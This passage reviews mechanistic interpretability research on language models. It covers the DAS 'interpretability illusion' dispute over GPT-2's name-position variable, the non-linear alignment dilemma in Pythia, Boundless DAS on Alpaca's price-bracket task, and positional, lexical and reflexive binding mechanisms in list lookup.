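| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The residual-stream result is good evidence for the position variable. The IIA on an unseen template is about 75%, well short of 100%, but the token signal may explain part of the gap. Both sentences in a pair repeat the same name, so after the swap the token signal still steers the name movers away from that name.

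Two further checks that don't rely on the swapped model's answers support this direction. Only the heads known to carry the position signal wrote different amounts along the direction for the two name orders. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions.

The researchers also sampled passages from OpenWebText and examined those where the position direction was unusually active or inactive. This extended the analysis to text outside the templates, but examining selected passages doesn't measure IIA.

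Oddly, swapping one direction in the MLP removed almost half of the model's preference, but swapping the full vector, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened it.

### How swapping a part can do more than swapping the whole

Makelov and colleagues built a small network that shows how this can happen. It has three hidden neurons, and its output is 2·h₂ + h₃. Suppose the input is 1 if the repeated name came first and −1 if it came second. Both h₁ and h₃ copy the input, while h₂ is always 0. The output therefore equals the input, and all the signal travels through h₃.

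The neuron h₁ tracks the variable but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect the output but never changes. In the plane of these two neurons, we take the input 1, at (1, 0), as the base and the input −1, at (−1, 0), as the source.

Swapping both neurons moves the base to (−1, 0). The output stays at 1, because h₂ is still 0 and h₃ still carries the base's value. Swapping only along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 has a different result:

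- The base's component along the diagonal is (½, ½), which leaves (½, −½).
- The source's component along the diagonal is (−½, −½).
- Adding the source's component to what is left of the base gives (0, −1).

The second neuron is now −1, a value it doesn't take on either input. The output becomes 2·(−1) + 1 = −1, which is the source's answer, so the swap succeeds at a site that played no part in the original computation.

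The diagonal works because it combines h₁, which correlates with the variable, with h₂, which can change the output. Makelov and colleagues call the h₁ direction *causally disconnected* and the h₂ direction *dormant*. DAS is likely to find such combinations because it searches for any direction that makes the swaps succeed.

This can happen in a real MLP. The MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations cannot affect anything later. When the researchers removed the part of their learned direction that lay in those dimensions, the drop in preference fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. Swapping that part alone has no effect, so it must have contributed mainly through its correlation with P.

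They also ran DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the change caused by each swap to the real MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect than the original. Such a direction seems to exist because of the MLP's position in the network, regardless of what the MLP has learned. They expect to find one in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream.

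The MLP direction kept its effect on the unseen template, with new names and objects, so a frozen-alignment test can't rule out this kind of illusion. The artificial pathway will still work on new sentences if the disconnected part tracks the variable there too.

### What Wu and colleagues dispute

A few weeks later, the developers of DAS and several colleagues responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger et al., 2024). They repeated the experiment and got nearly the same numbers, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so the dispute is about how to interpret the results.

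They consider an IIA of 4% a failure to find any structure, and they object to measuring success by the drop in the model's preference for the right name. If a swap lowers that name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25%, with the other name taking the rest, the log-odds halve but the answer does not change. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components in GPT-2 contribute to the preference, so swapping one might only weaken it, but swapping three with the same effect could reverse it.

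Both points are fair, but a researcher relying on IIA would not have drawn the wrong conclusion about this MLP. Even a 100-dimensional subspace in this MLP reached an IIA of only 13%, compared with 89% in the residual stream.

The illusion was stronger in a second experiment, on factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. Swapping one MLP direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and the effect again disappeared without the disconnected part. But Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to return the source's answer, which is not an interesting high-level model, and that it would probably fail on other facts. They wanted each direction to be trained on many examples and tested on a separate set.

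Another objection is that the test for illusions also rejects good directions. In the three-neuron network, h₃ carries the signal. Wu and colleagues took the direction (0, 0, 1) and removed the part that cannot affect the output, which left (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping along that remainder gave 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would count as an illusion under this test.

This counterexample depends on the length of the remainder. The swap formula requires a direction of length one, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives an output of 5. A footnote in the reply states that rescaling would make the result worse, but it makes the result better. Rescaling still doesn't fix the test, because the diagonal direction then passes too. Only the direction (0, 2, 1) affects the output in this network, and both candidates reduce to it. The example is too small to show whether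 the test can separate real directions from illusory ones.

Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues disagree more fundamentally about what counts as part of a mechanism. Wu and colleagues don't find it suspicious that a direction lies partly in dimensions later layers ignore, because activations vary with the inputs and nothing confines that variation to the dimensions that matter later. They would call the MLP result a discovery about distributed representations. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two subspaces that both carry the position signal and normally cancel out, so that swapping one of them disrupts the cancellation. In their toy network, rotating the axes even makes the diagonal look like the real carrier and h₃ like a mixture.

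They still think cancellation is unlikely, because every MLP along the path would need to contain such a pair. The random-weight experiment makes their view more convincing, since training had given that MLP no role in the task. However, this argument only makes one explanation more plausible, and the swaps alone do not establish which is correct.

The two sides are closer in practice than their titles suggest. Both found the position variable in the residual stream, and Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the paper it criticises. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream because no earlier component can bypass it at that token. They also recommend checking the result by other means.

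In their reply, Wu and colleagues also examined how the variable arises. IIA for P was about 11% in the residual stream entering layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads, and 69% in the stream leaving it. No single head scored above 0%, and the two most important heads together scored under 20%, so the variable seems to be spread over many heads. They also aligned a second variable, the correct name itself, which appeared from layer 9 onward.

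### Any algorithm can fit any network

Both sides of this dispute used linear subspaces, which the definition of causal abstraction does not require. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues examined what happens without the linearity restriction.

A more general alignment uses an invertible function φ, which re-describes the activations at a site as a new list of coordinates. The researcher swaps some of those coordinates and converts the result back:

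new activation = φ⁻¹(chosen coordinates from φ(source), the rest from φ(base))

In ordinary DAS, φ is a rotation. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as the set of all texts is.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
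3. At every layer, each possible answer has some set of activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task on every input.

These conditions are fairly weak, apart from perfect accuracy. The researchers proved that transformers with random weights satisfy the second condition with probability one, if rounding is ignored. The third can fail for language models with large vocabularies, though earlier work suggests that this is rare.

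In the proof, φ does the computation. There are only countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, so φ can give every input a code in which each coordinate alone identifies the input. Swapping a coordinate between two different inputs then produces a mixed code that identifies both the base and the source, which is enough to work out the algorithm's prediction. No ordinary run uses this mixed code, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any activations that make the network give the predicted answer.

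In effect, φ contains a lookup table for the results of every swap. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer. The researchers describe this as "extreme overfitting". Their theorem shows that a suitable φ exists. It does not show that gradient descent can find it or that a φ learned from examples will work on new inputs.

### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

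Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiment using a second, invertible neural network as φ. With a rotation, IIA for the equality algorithm again fell sharply by the third layer, but with a ten-layer non-linear φ it was close to perfect in every layer. The earlier finding that the equalities are easiest to locate in the first layer therefore depends on restricting the search to linear subspaces.

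They then tried networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality. The most complex φ still reached an IIA of over 80%. They computed IIA on 10,000 held-out swaps with newly drawn random vectors, so this was not simple memorisation. The untrained layer probably preserved enough information about its input for φ itself to learn the equality task.

With non-linear alignments, IIA still stayed near 50% for the rival algorithm that stores the first object's identity, despite the theorem. The researchers attributed this to the limited capacity of φ. IIA on the training data exceeded 99% with 1,000 training swaps, but was no higher than 55% with 1.28 million. No two of 1.28 million inputs gave the same activations, so the information about the objects was present but hard to extract.

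A more direct test used networks whose algorithm the researchers knew because they had trained it in. The task was to compute

(a = b and c = d) or (c = d and e = f)

One algorithm evaluates the two bracketed parts and then combines them. Another checks whether c = d, separately checks whether a = b or e = f, and requires both results to be true. The two always give the same answer, but they have different intermediate variables.

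| Algorithm trained into the network | Linear IIA, trained-in algorithm | Linear IIA, other algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Two bracketed parts | about 1.00 | about 0.75 |
| c = d checked separately | about 1.00 | about 0.65 |

These scores are for the second layer, where the researchers had trained the variables into the network. Linear alignments identified the right algorithm in both networks. With a non-linear φ, both algorithms scored close to 100%, so a researcher could not have told from those scores alone which algorithm the network was using.

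### Perfect scores on the names task

Sutter and colleagues studied indirect object identification in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They tested four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their high-level model had a variable for the order in which the names appear, and it could output only the first token of one of the two names. They trained φ with two passes over a million swaps and exchanged half of the coordinates at a middle layer.

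With a non-linear φ, IIA was 100% in randomly initialised models of all four sizes, even though these untrained models could not do the task. After full training, only the two larger models could do it. The algorithm could still be aligned with the two smaller ones, but less well than before training.

The researchers followed the largest model through its training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer φ gave near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the first. The IIA of linear alignments instead rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and approached 100% only when training was complete.

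The researchers checked five further versions of the largest model, trained from different random seeds, and found perfect non-linear alignments in most cases. One version never learned the task, and for another they found no good alignment, which they attribute to poor training of φ.

A high IIA on the template used for fitting therefore cannot by itself show that a network uses the proposed mechanism, because even networks that could not do the task could reach a perfect score. Some earlier studies, including one of price comparison in the language model Alpaca, had used untrained networks as a control.

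### Tests with new names

The main test set for Pythia contained no sentences from the training set, but it used the same names. In an appendix, Sutter and colleagues report a stricter test on the 410-million-parameter model, using one set of names to fit φ and another to score it.

| Pythia 410M, scored on new names | Result |
|---|---|
| Untrained, non-linear alignment | No alignment found |
| Fully trained, non-linear alignment | Perfect IIA |
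| Fully trained, linear alignment | Fairly high IIA |

The untrained model's perfect score therefore depended on particular names. In the trained model, φ could use something that different names had in common, as expected if the model represents the order of the names. The paper's discussion says that the learned alignment "fails to generalise" to new names, but the appendix shows this failure only for the untrained model.

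Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should have a central role in causal abstraction, and this experiment supports them. Testing on new names distinguished a trained model from an untrained one, which the original score could not do. But their equality experiment shows that new inputs are not always enough, since the untrained network there scored over 80% on vectors it had never received. Running the same held-out test on an untrained copy of the network is safer, because it shows how much of the score φ can produce without the network's training.

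Restricting φ to linear functions is another safeguard. Linear alignments identified the right algorithm when the researchers already knew it, and tracked Pythia's progress on the names task. The researchers say they lean toward linear representations because of these results but cannot formally justify the preference. There is also evidence that networks store some variables non-linearly, which a linear search could miss. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a flexible alignment can fit an algorithm the network does not use, while a restricted one can miss an algorithm it does use.

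Using new names does not change the sentence frame. Makelov and colleagues changed both the names and the frame, but they kept the names at the same token positions. Neither team measured IIA on sentences from ordinary text.

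## Price comparison in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) explicitly tested transfer some months before the dispute over the names task. They studied Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model that Stanford researchers made by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. Alpaca had no special training for the task, unlike the networks in the equality and entailment experiments. In Stanford's summary of the project, *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), the researchers cite the criticism that findings in this field "may only work with a specific setup". They therefore ran frozen-alignment tests on several kinds of new prompt.

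### Four ways to compare prices

Each prompt tells Alpaca to "say yes only if it costs between" two dollar amounts, and no otherwise, then gives a third amount. With limits of 1.30 and 8.55, the right answer is "Yes" for 3.50 and "No" for 9.50. All amounts lie between 0.00 and 9.99. The researchers kept the gap between the two limits at 2.50 to 7.50 dollars because Alpaca made errors on narrower and wider gaps. With gaps of that size, it answered 85% of prompts correctly.

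They also had trouble finding a suitable task. The task needed an intermediate step, which "say yes if it costs more than 2.50 dollars" doesn't have. They tried mathematics, logic, question answering and code on several models of similar size, but mostly struggled to find tasks the models did well.

They proposed four high-level models:

- **Lower limit.** One variable records whether the amount is above the lower limit. The last step checks the upper limit.
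- **Both limits.** Two variables record whether the amount is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one.
- **Midpoint.** The variable is the midpoint of the bracket. The answer is "Yes" if the amount is no further from the midpoint than half the bracket's width.
- **Whole bracket.** The variable is the pair of limits, and the last step compares the amount with both.

All four models give the right answer on every prompt, so only swaps can distinguish them. Suppose the base prompt has limits of 2.50 and 7.50 and an amount of 1.50, and the source prompt has limits of 3.50 and 8.50 and an amount of 9.50. The right answer to both is "No". If the swap carries over the result of the source's lower-limit check, the base's amount counts as above its lower limit. It is also below the upper limit, so the prediction is "Yes". If the swap carries over the source's bracket, 1.50 is below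 the source's lower limit of 3.50, so the prediction is "No". The midpoint model also predicts "No", because 1.50 is 4.50 away from the source's midpoint of 6.00 and the base's bracket allows a distance of at most 2.50.

The lower-limit and both-limits models are compatible. They predict the same result when the lower-limit check is the variable swapped, and the both-limits model adds a claim about the upper limit.

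### Learning the size of the subspace

In ordinary DAS the researcher chooses the number of directions to swap. Alpaca has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so nobody could try every size, and trying only a few might miss the right one. *Boundless DAS*, which Wu and colleagues introduced for this study, learns the size along with the directions. It rotates all 4,096 coordinates and learns two boundaries, b₁ and b₂, between which the coordinates belong to the variable. Coordinate i gets the weight

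mᵢ = σ((i − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − i)/β)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The swap then blends the two inputs:

new coordinate i = (1 − mᵢ)·base + mᵢ·source

When β is large, the weights change gradually from one coordinate to the next, so gradient descent can adjust a boundary. A sharp cut-off would provide no gradient. The researchers lowered β from 50 to 0.1 during training, which sharpened the boundaries, and rounded the weights to 0 or 1 before scoring.

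Where the search succeeded, each variable took up 5–10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 directions. Where it failed, the subspace shrank to nothing. The tutorial code from *Boundless DAS* (Wu 2023) penalizes larger subspaces, which would explain the shrinking.

Overfitting is a more serious worry in Alpaca than in the equality experiment, where the examples far outnumbered the entries in the rotation. The search used 20,000 examples to fit a rotation with 16.8 million entries. The scores come from 1,000 separate examples, but those use the same prompt as the 20,000.

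### Alpaca checks the limits

Wu and colleagues searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. The table gives the best IIA for each high-level model, with the approximate score of a random rotation for comparison.

| High-level model | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both limits | 0.86 | 0.50 |
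| Midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Whole bracket | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two limit-checking models score at or above Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85. This is possible because the high-level model always predicts the right answer, and a value from the source input can correct a comparison that Alpaca got wrong on the base input.

The score is evidence against the subspace holding the amount itself and leaving the comparison to later layers. That would have resembled the entailment subspace in BERT, which turned out to hold two nouns. For example, if both inputs have limits of 2.50 and 7.50, the base amount is 5.00 and the source amount is 9.00, swapping the lower-limit check should leave the answer at "Yes", but swapping the amount would change it to "No". With those limits and amounts spread evenly from 0 to 10, a subspace that held the amount would match the lower-limit model's predictions only about 69%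 of the time.

The evidence against the midpoint and whole-bracket models is less complete. The variables in both models depend only on the limits, which appear in the prompt before the amount does. Alpaca could represent these variables at those earlier tokens, which the researchers did not test.

The limit checks were easiest to find around layer 10, at a token just after the amount. IIA fell at the next few tokens and rose again at the last one, so Alpaca seems to compute the comparisons early and copy them to the token where it produces its answer. Wu's tutorial repeats the lower-limit search at a single site in layer 15 and gets an IIA of 0.96 on held-out examples. Alpaca's task accuracy on the tutorial's own sample of prompts is 0.92.

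The researchers also ran swaps on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answers wrongly. The best IIA for the both-limits model was 0.71, and they suggest that Alpaca goes through the same steps on these prompts and narrowly misses the right output. They compare the 0.71 with Alpaca's accuracy of 0% on these prompts, which makes the result look stronger than it is. A swap with no effect leaves Alpaca's wrong answer in place, and that answer matches the prediction whenever the swap should have reversed the right one. If half of the swaps should reverse the right answer, a site with no influence scores 0.50.

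### New brackets, prefixes and answer words

For the first transfer test, Wu and colleagues learned a new alignment for the lower-limit model on prompts with a single bracket, 5.49 to 8.49 dollars. They then froze the alignment and scored it on the bracket from 2.51 to 5.51. The other two tests used the both-limits model. In one, they began the prompt with one of twenty short, irrelevant sentences that GPT-4 had written, such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights." In the other, they told Alpaca to say "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

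The last column of the table shows how closely the pattern of scores across layers and tokens matched the pattern in the main experiment.

| Prompts | Task accuracy | Best IIA | Correlation across sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket used for fitting | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Unseen bracket | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant prefixes | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| True/False | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

An alignment learned on one bracket could have picked out a subspace that only separates amounts above 5.49 from amounts below it. On the unseen bracket, that subspace would not distinguish 2.00 from 4.00, although only 4.00 is above the lower limit. The score of 0.95 on the bracket test is therefore good evidence that the subspace holds the result of the comparison, whatever the limit is.

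The prefixes are irrelevant to the answer, but they shift every later token further along the prompt, so an alignment tied to absolute positions would have failed.

Only the True/False prompts gave clearly different results. IIA dropped in the top layers at the last token, and when the researchers excluded the top three layers at that token, the correlation with the main experiment rose from 0.87 to 0.92. They conclude that Alpaca combines its intermediate computation with the required answer words only at a late stage. If so, a subspace learned near the output partly encodes the word "yes" and transfers poorly when the answer should be "True", while earlier sites encode the comparison and transfer well.

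### Random rotations and an untrained network

A search with millions of parameters might find an apparent match in any network. To test how much the learned directions contributed, Wu and colleagues replaced them with random ones but kept the learned sizes. At layer 10, at the token just after the amount, IIA for the both-limits model fell from 0.83 to 0.53.

They also ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA model with random weights, which got almost none of the prompts right. IIA ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token, while always giving the most common answer would score 66%. The researchers found that the search had learned swaps that raised the probability of "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between the two cases. They found that such swaps could just as well make the network favour "dog" and "give". Even so, the IIA was far below the perfect scores that non-linear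 alignments reached in untrained networks in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

The untrained network's IIA was respectable on the original prompt but dropped to 0% on every transfer test, which showed that the alignment was due to chance. It also dropped to 0% when the researchers applied the alignment to another untrained LLaMA with different random weights. A constant "yes" or "no" would have scored well above zero, so the network presumably no longer produced either word after the swap.

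Zero is too low a baseline for Alpaca, however. Alpaca already answers "yes" or "no" by itself, so a site with no influence would probably score about 0.5 on the prefix and True/False tests. A score of 0.83 is still well above that.

As in the three-neuron example, a swap may also put the network into a state it would never reach on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, reran the lower-limit experiment from the tutorial and found that the swapped activations drift away from Alpaca's natural ones. They then added a term to the training objective that pulls each swapped activation toward the average of natural activations with the same variable values. With a small weight, this term reduced the drift without lowering IIA, so at least some of the drift isn't needed for a high score on this task.

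Drift also matters for transfer. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which the same swap gives the expected answer in one context but not in another, because the unnatural activations switch on a part of the network that is normally inactive. In their experiments on synthetic data, alignments that drifted more during training scored lower on new classes, and drift accounted for about 73% of the variation across 30 runs. They recommend testing swaps in varied contexts. Alpaca's alignment passed a modest test of this kind with the twenty prefixes.

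### How different the new prompts are

None of the transfer tests rewords the comparison. The new bracket changes only the numbers, and the prefixes add text around the unchanged sentence. Only the True/False prompts paraphrase anything, and they change just the names of the answers, keeping "costs between" and the two amounts word for word. A fuller paraphrase might ask whether 3.50 is "at least 2.50 but no more than 7.50", or describe a customer with a minimum and a maximum budget.

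In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) later phrased the task as a question and changed the currency, but they used a different model and fitted a new alignment. Their work therefore doesn't show whether Alpaca's alignment would still hold if the prompt were reworded.

In their 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues, Wu and colleagues call the Alpaca tests "ambitious, out-of-domain evaluations". The tests were ambitious for 2023, when few studies of this kind froze an alignment and then changed the prompt. "Out-of-domain" seems too strong, because the prompts share their central sentence with the training data. In the original paper's appendix, the researchers address the objection that all their tasks belong to one family. They reply that the public models of the time could not solve harder, multi-step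 puzzles, which explains the choice of task but does not resolve the objection.

Alpaca also did well on all the new prompts, with at least 84% accuracy. The tests therefore do not cover the narrow and wide brackets that the researchers excluded, such as 4.00 to 5.00.

Each reported score is also the maximum over all the sites (layers and tokens) searched, from the best of three training runs. Wu and colleagues justify taking the best run by arguing that gradient descent can get stuck, and that a single good alignment is enough to show that one exists. Taking the maximum over sites is harder to defend in a transfer test. Although the subspace at each site stays frozen, the best-scoring site can change from one set of prompts to the next, and someone using the alignment on unlabelled text could not choose the site this way. A stricter test would pick the site on the original prompts and report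 its score on the new ones. For the brackets and prefixes, the result would probably be much the same, given correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. The choice matters more for the True/False prompts, because a researcher who had picked a site close to the output would have seen the transfer weaken.

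## Matching names to objects in a list

Wu and colleagues found the same limit checks in Alpaca on every kind of prompt they tried. The standard account of how language models look up items in a list, however, worked for two or three items but failed in the middle of longer lists. The researchers who showed this replaced it with an account that combines three mechanisms.

A typical prompt is "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" To answer "Ann", a model has to keep track of which name goes with which food. Researchers call this *binding*. Because the researchers made up the pairs, the model can't have learned them in training, so the information has to be somewhere in its activations. Pete and jam form one *group*, and Ann and pie form another.

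### Retrieval by position

On the earlier account, the model works out that "pie" is in the second group and then returns the name in the second group.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) provided some of the groundwork in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They gave the language model LLaMA 30B prompts about two people who live in the capitals of two countries, and proposed that the model attaches the same marker, a *binding ID*, to each person and their country. They estimated the difference between the first pair's marker and the second's by averaging over many prompts, then used it to swap the two people's markers. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 1%, because the model now gave each person the other's capital. When they swapped the countries' markers as well, accuracy returned to at least 97%.

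Moving the people or the countries to other token positions made little difference. The markers could still record the order of the groups, but with two groups, this would only distinguish the first from the second.

Two later studies used lists of seven boxes, each holding an object. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, asked Llama-7B what a labelled box contained, and concluded that the model was "primarily using positional information". Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction in Llama 2's activations that tracks a box's place in the list. In one of their prompts, the boxes held coffee, a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat. As they pushed the first box's activations along the direction in six steps, the model's answer changed from coffee to stone,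 map, map, string, watch and meat, which matches the list except that the second "map" should have been "coat".

Short lists also suited the models of the time. Llama-7B answered only 66% of the seven-box questions correctly. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, later measured how many pairs various models can recall. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, recall dropped more than halfway to chance once the list reached three to six pairs.

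### One swap, three predictions

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 groups. All nine did two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians at a festival. Two did all ten tasks, which also covered subjects such as laboratory experiments, sports and entries in a Python dictionary.

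The researchers compared three high-level models, each with a single variable:

- **Positional.** The variable is the place in the list of the group that the question is about. The last step returns the requested item from the group at that place.
- **Lexical.** The variable is the item named in the question. The last step finds the group containing that item and returns its partner.
- **Reflexive.** The variable is a pointer to the answer itself. The last step finds that item in the list and returns it.

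All three give the right answer on every unaltered prompt, so the researchers built pairs of prompts for which the three give different answers after a swap. In this example, each group is a person and what that person loves.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
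| Source | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They swapped the full vector at the last token of the prompt, in the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. The source's question is about Ann, who is in the second group there and loves pie. The three accounts therefore disagree about what the altered base should produce:

| Account | What the swap carries over | Predicted answer |
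|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second group" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| The site has no influence | nothing | tea |

This test needs at least four groups. With two groups, there are only two possible answers, so three accounts can't each predict a different one. With three groups they can, but one of them then predicts the answer that would appear if the swap had no effect.

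The reflexive mechanism exists because language models process text from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "Tim" can't record what Tim loves, because the model hasn't reached "tea" yet. The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea". But the activations at "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim". When the model reaches "tea" in the question, it can fetch that pointer and follow it to the name.

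Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by blocking attention between tokens. When the question asked for the first item in a group, they stopped the item named in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence in the list or to the token just after that occurrence. Accuracy fell to 6%. When the question asked for the second item, they stopped the item named in the question from attending to any item in the list, and accuracy was still 90%. This fits the proposal that the lexical signal can come from the question alone, while the model has to get the reflexive pointer from the list.

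The example above cannot distinguish a reflexive pointer from a vector that already held the finished answer, because "pie" is also the source's own answer. The researchers therefore changed the source so that its answer was "cod", which does not occur in the base. Gemma 2 2B did not answer "cod", as expected if the vector held a pointer that now had nothing to point to. The same swap one layer later did produce "cod", so the model was able to name an item outside the list.

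### The middle of the list

With 20 groups, the positional account predicted Gemma 2 2B's answers well when the swap pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but it explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. The lexical mechanism explained much of the rest when the question asked for the last item in a group, and the reflexive mechanism did when it asked for the first. The pattern was similar across the nine models, though position mattered more in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones.

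Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions, but they clustered around the group that the positional account predicted. The model seems to represent position in the list only roughly and to need the other two mechanisms to select the exact group. The earlier account was therefore right that the model uses position, but it overstated how precise the positional signal is and left out the other two mechanisms.

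The researchers swapped the full vector, so a poor choice of subspace can't explain the failure. If position in the list were the only information in that vector that affected the answer, the swap would always produce the positional answer.

They also separated the effect of the number of groups from that of text length by padding shorter lists to the length of a 20-group prompt. The results stayed close to those for the same lists without padding, so over this range, the number of groups mattered much more than the number of tokens.

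Short lists hid the problem because a list of two has no middle and a list of three has only one middle group. The design of earlier swaps may also have contributed. In Prakash and colleagues' position test, the base and the source had no boxes or objects in common, so a lexical or reflexive pointer from the source had no match in the base. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that a model falls back on position alone in such cases. Swaps of this kind can show that a model uses position, but not that it uses only position. Prakash's team did test labels and objects separately.

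Task accuracy doesn't reveal the split between the ends and the middle of the list either. Gemma 2 2B answered more than 98% of prompts correctly in a ten-group task used in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, whose method found the split automatically.

### Combining the three mechanisms

To turn these observations into a testable high-level model, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each group in the list a score:

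Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1[i = i_L] + w_ref[i_R] · 1[i = i_R]

σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

Here Yᵢ is the score for the requested item in group i, and n is the number of groups. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to groups i_P, i_L and i_R. The first term is a bell curve centred on i_P, so it also adds to the scores of nearby groups. Its width, σ, depends on how far down the list i_P is. The other two terms each add to the score of a single group, by an amount that depends on that group's place in the list.

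In the example with Ann and Tim, i_P is 2, i_L is 1 and i_R is 3. "Jam" gets the bell curve's peak value. "Ale" and "pie" each get a smaller value from the curve plus a bonus of their own, and "tea" gets only a value from the curve's tail.

For lists of 20 groups, the formula has 44 parameters, which the researchers fitted to Gemma 2 2B's behaviour on the music task. Each group in this task contains a musician, a genre and an instrument. For each of the 20³ = 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, they ran 150 swaps (1.2 million in all) and averaged the model's output probabilities. They used 70% of the combinations to fit the formula and kept 15% for the final test.

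The score is Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. The columns show which item of the group the question asked for.

| High-level model | First item | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
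| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position alone, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position alone, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Uniform guess | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The combined model averages 0.95. A model of the earlier account, which always picks the exact positional group, averages 0.44, below the 0.50 for guessing uniformly among the groups. For Qwen 2.5 7B on the same task, the exact-position model does about as well as uniform guessing, and the combined model averages 0.93.

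The gap between 0.95 and 0.44 overstates the importance of the two added mechanisms. A model that puts all its probability on one group scores very badly whenever the network's answers are spread out. Position alone averages about 0.76 once the formula uses a bell curve to allow for imprecision, and this change accounts for more than half of the improvement. The lexical and reflexive terms account for the rest, and the table shows that each matters most where the swap results suggested it would.

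A similarity of 0.95 is not comparable to an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 95%. The formula predicts an average over 150 swaps with different names and objects, so it can fit well even if individual prompts vary a lot. The test combinations were new, but they came from the same task with the same number of groups. The fitted weights can't be applied directly to a list of 30, because the lexical and reflexive terms have no weights for positions beyond the twentieth.

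### New phrasings and filler sentences

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then changed the text around the groups. For the box and music tasks, they wrote 12 phrasings of the clause and chose one at random for each group. The phrasings for the box task included "stored in", "left in" and "ended up in". The findings were the same for both models they tested, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

This is good evidence that the mechanisms don't depend on repeating one exact clause. But the paper's example phrasings all name the object before the box. Reversing that order in some of the groups would have been a harder test, because the order determines whether the model can use the lexical or the reflexive mechanism.

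For the other test, they wrote 1,000 filler sentences, such as "this is a known fact", and put them between the groups in the box task. They used up to 500 tokens of filler per group, about 10,000 tokens in all, and reported the results for Gemma 2 2B. The pattern of swap effects changed little at first, even when the text was ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional one became less precise but accounted for a slightly larger share of the answers. At 10,000 tokens, positional information had nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group, but remained stronger in the second half.

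The three mechanisms therefore still described the model's behaviour, but their relative contributions had changed. The researchers suggest this change might help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

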